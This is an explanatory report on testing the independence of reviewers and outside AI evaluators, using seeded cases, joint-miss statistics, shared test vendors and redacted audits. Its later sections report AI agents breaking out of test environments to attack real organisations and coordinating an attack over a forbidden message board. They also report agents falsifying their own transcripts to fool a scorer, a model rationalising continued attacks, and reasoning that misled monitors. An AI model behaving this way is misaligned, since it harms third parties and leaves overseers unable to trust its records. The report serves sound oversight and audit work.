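Airports have used seeded cases for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the threat images inserted into X-ray pictures of baggage. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the resulting pictures. About 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the pictures where the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had used a bag.

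A screener who learns to recognise unrealistic inserted pictures will score better without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the pictures looked realistic. A payments company would have the same problem if it made its seeded invoices from a template.

They also used the airport's records to calculate how often screeners missed each threat image over a year. These rates estimate θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the share of reviewers who would get a particular case wrong. An organisation can average the squares of these rates to estimate how often two reviewers would both miss the same case, even if only one person sees it at a time. This estimate accounts for some cases being hard for everyone, but a fault that misled everyone on a single day would barely change it, because the rates are averaged over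 a year.

*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) programme for testing airport screeners with threat images. Incompatible software kept the images off for an extended period on some new X-ray machines. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no test results, and TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. The lack of reported misses at those airports was therefore not evidence that screeners were catching threats.

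TSA also sent role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. Its local staff ran these tests until 2015, when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports. The contractor's results indicated that the earlier pass rates were probably too high. TSA was still looking for the reason when GAO reported the discrepancy. Local testers may have been easier to recognise, or more lenient, than outsiders.

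The two kinds of test also enter the system at different points. The software adds a threat image to the picture on the monitor, so it tests the screener but not whether the X-ray machine would show a real weapon. Roth's *TSA* (2015), congressional testimony by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, describes covert tests of whole checkpoints at eight airports, which revealed failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the scores on threat images.

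### The joint-miss ratio

With seeded harmful cases, the company can calculate the ratio of joint misses to those expected under independence for the whole panel:

joint-miss ratio = joint miss rate / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

Suppose the tester enters 1,000 harmful payments upstream. Alice misses 100 of them, Ben 120 and Carla 80. The table shows how their misses overlap.

| Reviewers | Payments they all missed | Expected if independent | Ratio |
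|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Ben | 34 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Alice and Carla | 15 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Ben and Carla | 16 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| All three | 12 | 0.96 | 12.5 |

Ben also missed 12 of the 15 payments that Alice and Carla both missed, so most of Carla's overlap with Alice comes from payments that all three reviewers missed. Looking only at pairs might hide this and suggest that Alice and Ben share a problem while Carla is fairly independent. The company should read those 12 payments. If nine of them broke a rule that the checklist omits, the company has probably found a cause.

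Twelve joint misses is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the count is about 6 to 21, which puts the ratio between roughly 6 and 22, even before allowing for uncertainty in the individual miss rates. The reviewers are very unlikely to be failing independently, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

A high ratio does not prove that a tool is faulty, either. In the earlier example, where only a fifth of harmful payments were difficult, the ratio is 25 although every component works. Among the difficult payments alone, it is 1. The company can distinguish a faulty tool from difficult cases by calculating the ratio for cases of similar difficulty, as long as it classifies the cases before the test. If it classifies a payment as difficult because everyone missed it, it will mistake every shared fault for difficulty.

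The ratio is also misleading for comparing panels. If three reviewers always miss the same cases, the ratio is 100 when each misses 10% and 10,000 when each misses 1%, although the second panel misses a tenth as many cases. The company should always report the joint miss rate beside the ratio.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is a checker's miss rate on the maker's own mistakes divided by the checker's miss rate on independently planted mistakes. If Alice approves 18% of the harmful payments that the AI agent proposes by itself but 10% of the planted ones, her ratio is 1.8, perhaps because the agent's explanations persuade her.

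Either ratio can be normal when the other is alarming. If the console misleads all three reviewers on 2% of harmful payments, regardless of who created the payments, Ghanem's ratio is 1 for each reviewer while the panel's joint-miss ratio is about 20. Ghanem advises calculating the coincident-failure ratio separately for each type of fault and recalculating it whenever a model changes, but he reports no experiment with it. For a payments company, the hard part would be finding the agent's harmful payments, including those that every reviewer approved.

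### How many seeded cases a claim needs

If the panel's true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n separate seeded cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if there are no joint misses, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most about 3/n. It needs about 300 harmful cases to claim a rate of at most 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%.

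These numbers apply only if there are no joint misses. One joint miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A panel can easily fail the test even when the claim about it is true. If three reviewers' true joint miss rate is 0.1%, they have a 95% chance of at least one joint miss in 3,000 cases. At 0.03%, the chance is still 59%.

If three reviewers each spend two minutes on a case at £30 an hour, reviewing 3,000 cases costs £9,000. Writing the cases costs another £15,000 if each takes ten minutes. The total of £24,000 is more than the £15,000 a year the company had for separating its reviewers.

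A smaller test can still refute a false claim. Before Carla changed her method, the four shared components led the panel to approve 2.04% of harmful payments. At that rate, 300 cases entered upstream would have produced about six joint misses, and the chance of none was about one in 480. The company could have learned that its claim of 0.1% was wrong for a tenth of the money, although 300 cases would have been too few to confirm a rate of 0.1% if it had been true.

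The calculation also assumes that the cases are separate trials drawn from the range of harmful payments the company might face. Three thousand copies of thirty forgeries provide little more evidence than thirty cases. Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose the console shows wrong account numbers on 1% of days. A tester who enters all the cases on one day has a 99% chance of missing the fault, compared with 8% if the cases are spread over 250 working days.

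The company could test some shared components more easily, without inventing harmful payments. A separate program could compare the account number on the reviewers' screens with the number on the original invoice for 30,000 ordinary payments. If all of them matched, the company could claim that the screens show the wrong account number for at most 0.01% of payments. This works only for faults that affect ordinary and harmful payments alike. It would probably not have revealed the altered interface at Bybit, which behaved normally except when the exchange used the targeted wallet.

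### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, capture-recapture, is a tempting way to estimate how many faults two reviewers have both missed.

Suppose Alice and Ben search the same batch of records and find 40 faults each, 32 of which are the same. Ben found 32 of Alice's 40, or 80%. If he was equally likely to find any other fault, his 40 are 80% of the total, so the total is 50:

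40 × 40 / 32 = 50

The two reviewers found 48 faults between them, which suggests that only two remain. But if their shared search tool hid another 20 faults from both, there are 70 faults and 22 remain. The hidden faults don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula.

When reviewers share weaknesses, the formula gives a lower, more reassuring estimate of the number of faults. If Alice and Ben had relied on the tool so completely that they found the same 40 faults, the formula would give a total of 40, with none left to find. The estimate also falls, though by less, when some faults are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

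Seeding known faults can correct this. Suppose the company puts 20 into the original records before the tool processes them, and the tool hides them as often as it hides real faults. Alice and Ben would then miss the same six or so of the 20, compared with about one if the estimate of 50 were right.

### Inventories, checklists and drills

Some of the most useful checks need no statistics. For a dependency inventory, each reviewer lists everything they use, and the company compares the lists with the trace of a real payment. The company can also compare when records change. Carla's supplier file changed every night to match the directory, which strongly suggested that one was a copy of the other.

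Engineers use a checklist for a similar purpose in IEC 61508-6, part of an international standard on the safety of electronic control systems. They score a design on factors such as physical separation, differences in technology, maintenance procedures and staff training. The score gives a value between 0.5% and 10% for β, the fraction of failures that are shared.

A company can use the standard's questions more safely than its numbers, because β was 20% in the earlier example with the faulty console, twice the highest value in the standard. The company might ask whether one person maintains two reviewers' tools, whether both tools receive updates on the same day, and whether anyone investigates each error for causes that could affect the other reviewers.

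A drill can expose a dependence that the inventory missed. The company might warn the people who handle urgent payments, switch off the commercial directory for an hour, and see who can still work. Before anyone had traced a payment, the company believed that Carla didn't need the directory. An hour's drill would have supported this false belief, because her copy of the directory would have stayed available until the next update. A drill lasting several days might have exposed her dependence, if anyone had noticed that her copy had stopped changing.

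The company should also time how long the system takes to stop. Ghanem recommends practising this and logging the results. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A drill that ended when someone answered the alarm would have missed that last delay, which was by far the longest.

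To find out whether reviewers notice wrong information, the company can deliberately introduce an error into the console. For example, the console might display the wrong account number on 20 test payments that can't go through. If Alice and Ben approve all 20 and Carla's telephone calls catch all 20, her method works against this fault. If she approves them too, her method isn't independent enough of the console to catch it. The drill doesn't show how often the console makes errors, and it can only test errors the company has thought of.

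### What each test can establish

The tests suit different questions, and none of them can prove that reviewers are independent under every condition.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement statistic | Whether reviewers give similar verdicts on a given mix of cases | Whether they miss the same harmful cases |
| Cases seeded in the review queue | Individual miss rates and shared difficulty while the tools work | How often a fault upstream misleads the panel |
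| Cases seeded where real ones enter | The joint miss rate under the conditions of the test | A rate below about 3/n, or the effect of a fault that was absent during the test |
| Coincident-failure ratio | Whether a reviewer is weaker on the agent's own mistakes | Whether several reviewers miss the same ones |
| Capture-recapture | Roughly how many findable faults remain, if the searches were independent | How many faults a shared tool hides |
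| Inventory and checklist | Which known components reviewers share | How often those components mislead them |
| Switching a component off | Who depends on it, and whether the system fails closed | Whether reviewers would notice wrong information from it |
| Showing a known error | Who notices that particular error | How often it occurs |

The payments company should start with the inventory and the drills, which cost little and could find faults before it seeds any test cases. It could then seed 300 harmful cases over a year. It needs thousands only if it wants to claim a false-approval rate near one in a thousand. The company gets about ten real harmful payments a year, so collecting 3,000 cases without seeding would take 300 years.

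## Judging outside evaluators who rely on company records or a common test vendor

The payments company could hire an outside firm to run these tests, much as AI developers ask outsiders to examine a model before release. If the release depends on the outsiders' verdict, they are reviewers too, and their independence depends on what they share with the developer and with one another. Their separate employers make them look more independent than Alice, Ben and Carla, but they may still work from the developer's logs or in a test environment that other evaluators also use.

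### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking that a system meets its requirements, describes three kinds of independence. Evaluators are technically independent if they form their own understanding of the system, use their own tools and did not help build it. They are managerially independent if they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the developer's approval. They are financially independent if someone other than the developer controls their budget.

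Suppose an evaluator tests the payments panel on the company's console and judges the results from the company's log. Neither financial independence nor a separate employer will reveal a fault in the console or the log. Managerial independence might expose a faulty log if the evaluator uses that freedom to request a record the company didn't offer, such as the bank statement. Only technical independence deals with tools directly. The standard lets evaluators share a tool, such as a simulator, when a separate one would cost too much, but they must first test it for faults that could hide errors in the system.

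For AI models, this means testing the test environment as well as the model. But the standard defines independence as independence from the developer, so two evaluators could both satisfy it while renting the same environment from a third company, and neither would have a reason to ask about the other.

### One test vendor and four AI developers

In 2026, models from four AI developers entered the systems of real organisations during tests in environments built by the same vendor, Irregular. Developers use these environments to measure how well their models can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. The environments should be sealed off from the internet, but some were connected to it.

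| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations' in three incidents, and others' in a fourth | Its own review in July; it found the fourth incident in August | 30 July; the fourth incident later |
| OpenAI | The operator of one real website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One company's | Irregular told it | Early August |
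| Google | Three companies' | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | September, after a newspaper report |

Anthropic found the fault first. It checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's account, describes its review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew that this was false. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

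The first review relied on an AI-driven search, which missed a set of transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions during a run) from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The outside investigation was therefore useful before the investigator had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had its Claude model examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

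Google's tests took place in May, but the public didn't learn of them until the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because they had done no harm and the model had stopped by itself each time. This reasoning considers only Google's model and doesn't address what others could have learned from the disclosure about a vendor they might also be using.

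### How good is the evidence for a common cause?

Irregular told CNBC that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same cause, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular later said the same of Google's incident. The developers' descriptions fit this claim, but they aren't four independent confirmations, because Meta learned of its incident from Irregular and OpenAI (2026) based parts of its account on Irregular's investigation. Anthropic's account supports the claim best because it started from Anthropic's own transcripts.

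Irregular's own post-mortem added little. It didn't give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the four developers are the only ones affected. Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* complained that it left key questions unanswered.

The exercises were a second shared component. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target company with the same name as a real one. The match would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but with the connection open, it led models to a real company that they believed was part of the exercise, or at least treated that way. The three developers haven't named the companies, so it's unclear whether their models attacked the same one.

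Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a slow way to find the fault. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Trying to open an outside web page from each test machine beforehand would probably have exposed the open connection within minutes. Anthropic's list of measures that it or Irregular could have taken begins with validating the internet paths and also includes monitoring the logs in real time.

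An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that same month suggests that monitoring can catch problems much sooner. AISI had deliberately given models internet access for a test that started on 25 July, and some of them went beyond what it had authorised. According to OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the 19 events, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity about an hour later. Network traffic was separate evidence, since it didn't depend on anyone reading what the models had written. The comparison is rough, because AISI knew its models were online and had more reason to watch the connection.

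OpenAI's Hugging Face incident doesn't belong in this group because it occurred in a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's environment was open by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes the same distinction. A count of causes should include one fault at Irregular and a separate one at OpenAI, however many developers and victims each involved.

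### What a shared vendor does to the evidence

The four developers are competitors with their own staff, models and security teams. That separation did little to keep these tests isolated from the internet, because all four depended on Irregular's configuration. If a regulator had asked each developer in June whether its tests were isolated, it might have received four sincere assurances based on the same mistaken belief. All four developers therefore belong in one set under the earlier method of listing who can fail together.

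Using one vendor also had an advantage. Once Anthropic had found the fault and told Irregular on 27 July, Irregular could warn the others. OpenAI heard two days later. Four separate vendors would each have had to find their own faults, though a fault at any one of them would have affected fewer developers. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A shared vendor spreads both faults and repairs to more developers, so whether it helps overall depends on how long faults go unnoticed. In this case, at least one environment was connected to the internet about six months before anyone noticed.

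These incidents show that test environments leaked, but Irregular could still have rated the models accurately. Internet access could have raised a model's score by letting it look up useful material, or lowered it by leading the model to spend hours on the wrong target. To find out whether it did either, someone would have to compare scores from runs of the same exercise with and without internet access.

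Anthropic does concede a different failure, that its own checks before release hadn't revealed how recklessly some of its models would act. It attributes this to never having tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Moving the same tests to another vendor wouldn't have filled that gap.

### Six days at OpenAI

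The Hugging Face incident led to a different kind of outside evaluation, in which the investigators had their own employers but depended on OpenAI for almost all their evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked there for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on a message board that they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

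METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 and used only for the analysis. It did fairly well on the standard's financial criterion.

Its managerial independence was weaker. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were outside the scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

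For these redactions, METR secured one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's opinion of what was important, but not OpenAI's.

### Checking whether the records were complete

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They also had a copy of the message board, which came from a different part of OpenAI's systems, so they could trace messages from one record to the other, much as the payments company traced a payment from the bank statement.

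On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators matched only three of those to an agent. A more careful search by OpenAI matched six, but fifteen messages is a very small sample. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

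OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and six to a likely agent, and failed to trace one. By the rule given earlier for seeded cases, one failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7% missing. METR's claim that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages is therefore slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. METR also estimates that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps.

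The larger set changed the findings as well as the margin of error. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If METR had published after the second visit, as it had offered to do, it would have reported that transcripts were missing but not that some of the remaining ones were unreliable.

Tracing can't reveal what is missing from both records, just as comparing two reviewers' lists of faults can't reveal a fault that both missed. Some agents also communicated through outside services, though METR judged from the transcripts that these channels carried only a small share of the messages. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its host system to alter the board's contents. METR saw no successful deletions and thought significant changes were unlikely, but it couldn't rule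 them out.

### Records that the AI system can change

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, showed an action or result that differed from what had happened. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but cautions that the most successful falsification might leave no sign in a transcript.

This is worse than an ordinary error rate of 7%. A log that loses entries at random makes an evaluator less certain but doesn't favour any conclusion, whereas these agents wanted their transcripts to show that they had followed the rules. Their reasoning suggests they meant to deceive an automated scorer rather than people, but an investigator would have read the same falsified lines.

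A record can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. Relying heavily on its models' written reasoning, Anthropic first said of the Irregular incidents that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew part of this explanation. When its researchers reran one model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

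The same written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the case it considers most worrying, because the model's argument that nothing was real misled them too. Anthropic's monitors that block actions while a model is running reliably caught such behaviour. An evaluator who reads only the model's explanations relies on the same evidence as any monitor that does the same, so one bad argument may mislead both.

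### An AI assistant from the company under investigation

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The earlier objection to letting one vendor's model both propose payments and help check them applies more strongly here.

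METR reports that the model made mistakes the investigators didn't notice for some time, including leaving out a large amount of data. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that the agent had been plainly deceptive. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

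The investigators checked some results by other means. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, though a few were off by hours. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. These checks are good evidence about the timing, but the investigators had no comparable check on their conclusions about what the agents intended. A second model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts, although models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

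### Objections to company-controlled access

Some critics argue that a company shouldn't be able to decide whether anyone investigates it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover incidents like OpenAI's. OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents, and Johnston said voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The main limit is that companies may invite investigators only when they expect to come out reasonably well. The published reports would then make the industry look better than it is, even if every report is accurate.

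METR's own account partly supports the critics. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they admit that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when asked. The successive visits support this, since OpenAI itself repeated the calculation that showed its first set of transcripts was inadequate. But METR had asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI it could do neither with the main model, which the company had deactivated.

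METR's next large review had more time but drew a similar complaint. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The review took about 11 weeks and relied on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

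Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but a reader who can't see the evidence should be less confident in the conclusion.

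McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the same question. If the two reports agree, that will be some evidence that METR read the data correctly, but much weaker evidence that the data were right, because both reports will depend on scores that Anthropic recorded.

METR is separately investigating the four incidents in Irregular's environments, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. Its initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR is allowed to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to give it confidential information. It still has to get the transcripts from Anthropic, so readers of its findings should first check whether it compared them with records held by Irregular or the affected organisations.

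### What rules and pledges ask of auditors

Rules on outside evaluation mostly concern who the auditor is and who pays. Two California bills are examples. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and bar them from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. SB 813, as proposed the same year, would let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI systems, with independence from the industry as one criterion for choosing them. These provisions address financial and managerial independence, but an auditor could satisfy all of them while working entirely from the developer's logs, and two certifying bodies could still send the models they assess to the same test vendor.

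The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to addressing the problem. With some exceptions, signatories should have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose the most serious risks. Evaluations should also be reproducible, meaning that someone who repeats one with the same inputs, code and conditions gets consistent results. Repeating an evaluation would expose a careless evaluator, but repeating it in the same faulty environment would reproduce the fault. Requiring evaluators to repeat the most important tests in a separately built environment would better protect against faults from a shared vendor.

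The White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. As the Associated Press and Forbes described it, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nothing in that description would stop the auditor from relying on the company's records, and no one can enforce the accord in court. Anyone who has to comply with an audit law, such as Illinois's SB 315, should check whether it requires disclosure of the tools and records that the auditor shares with the developer or other auditors, and whether it requires at least some of those records to be tested against another source.

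Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. McCandlish says METR's November report was separate from this commitment. An embedded evaluator can ask about a log on the day it changes, instead of reconstructing it weeks later, and may notice a record the company wouldn't have thought to offer. But evaluators who use the company's network, search tools and AI models every day also share more with the people they evaluate. The pledges would be more useful if they let evaluators keep their own copies of the logs, made before the company or its agents could change them.

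### Questions to put to an evaluator

Asking an outside evaluator the following questions can help someone decide how much weight to give the evaluation. The first is probably the most useful, because an evaluator who can't answer it has mainly checked whether the company's records agree with one another.

1. **What did you check against a record that the developer doesn't control?** For the payments panel this might be a bank statement. For an AI test it might be the network provider's traffic records, or the logs of an organisation that the model contacted.
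2. **Who chose the records you saw, and what share of the relevant activity do they cover?** A good answer includes a number and explains how the evaluator obtained it, as METR's tracing of random messages did.
3. **Could the system under evaluation have changed those records?** If so, the evaluator should say how it looked for changes and what kinds it could have missed.
4. **Who built the test environment, and who else uses it?** If two evaluations used the same vendor, their agreement is weak evidence about anything that the vendor's environment could affect.
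5. **Who tested the environment before the evaluation began?** The developer and the vendor may each assume that the other did. The evaluator should be able to produce the result of a test, such as a failed attempt to reach the internet.
6. **Which AI tools did you use, who made them, and how much of their work did a person check?** Extra checking matters most where the developer under evaluation supplied the tool.
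7. **What did the developer exclude?** This includes dates, models, staff and questions. An evaluator who wasn't allowed to examine the safeguards hasn't found them adequate.
8. **What could the developer remove from the report, and can you say whether it removed anything important?** If the evaluator isn't free to answer the second part, the reader should assume that it might have.
9. **What would you lose if your findings were unfavourable?** An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the developer for free use of its models, for data or for its next invitation.
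10. **Has anyone tested whether you would notice a fault?** The developer or a regulator could plant a known error in the records, as with seeded cases, and see whether the evaluator reports it.
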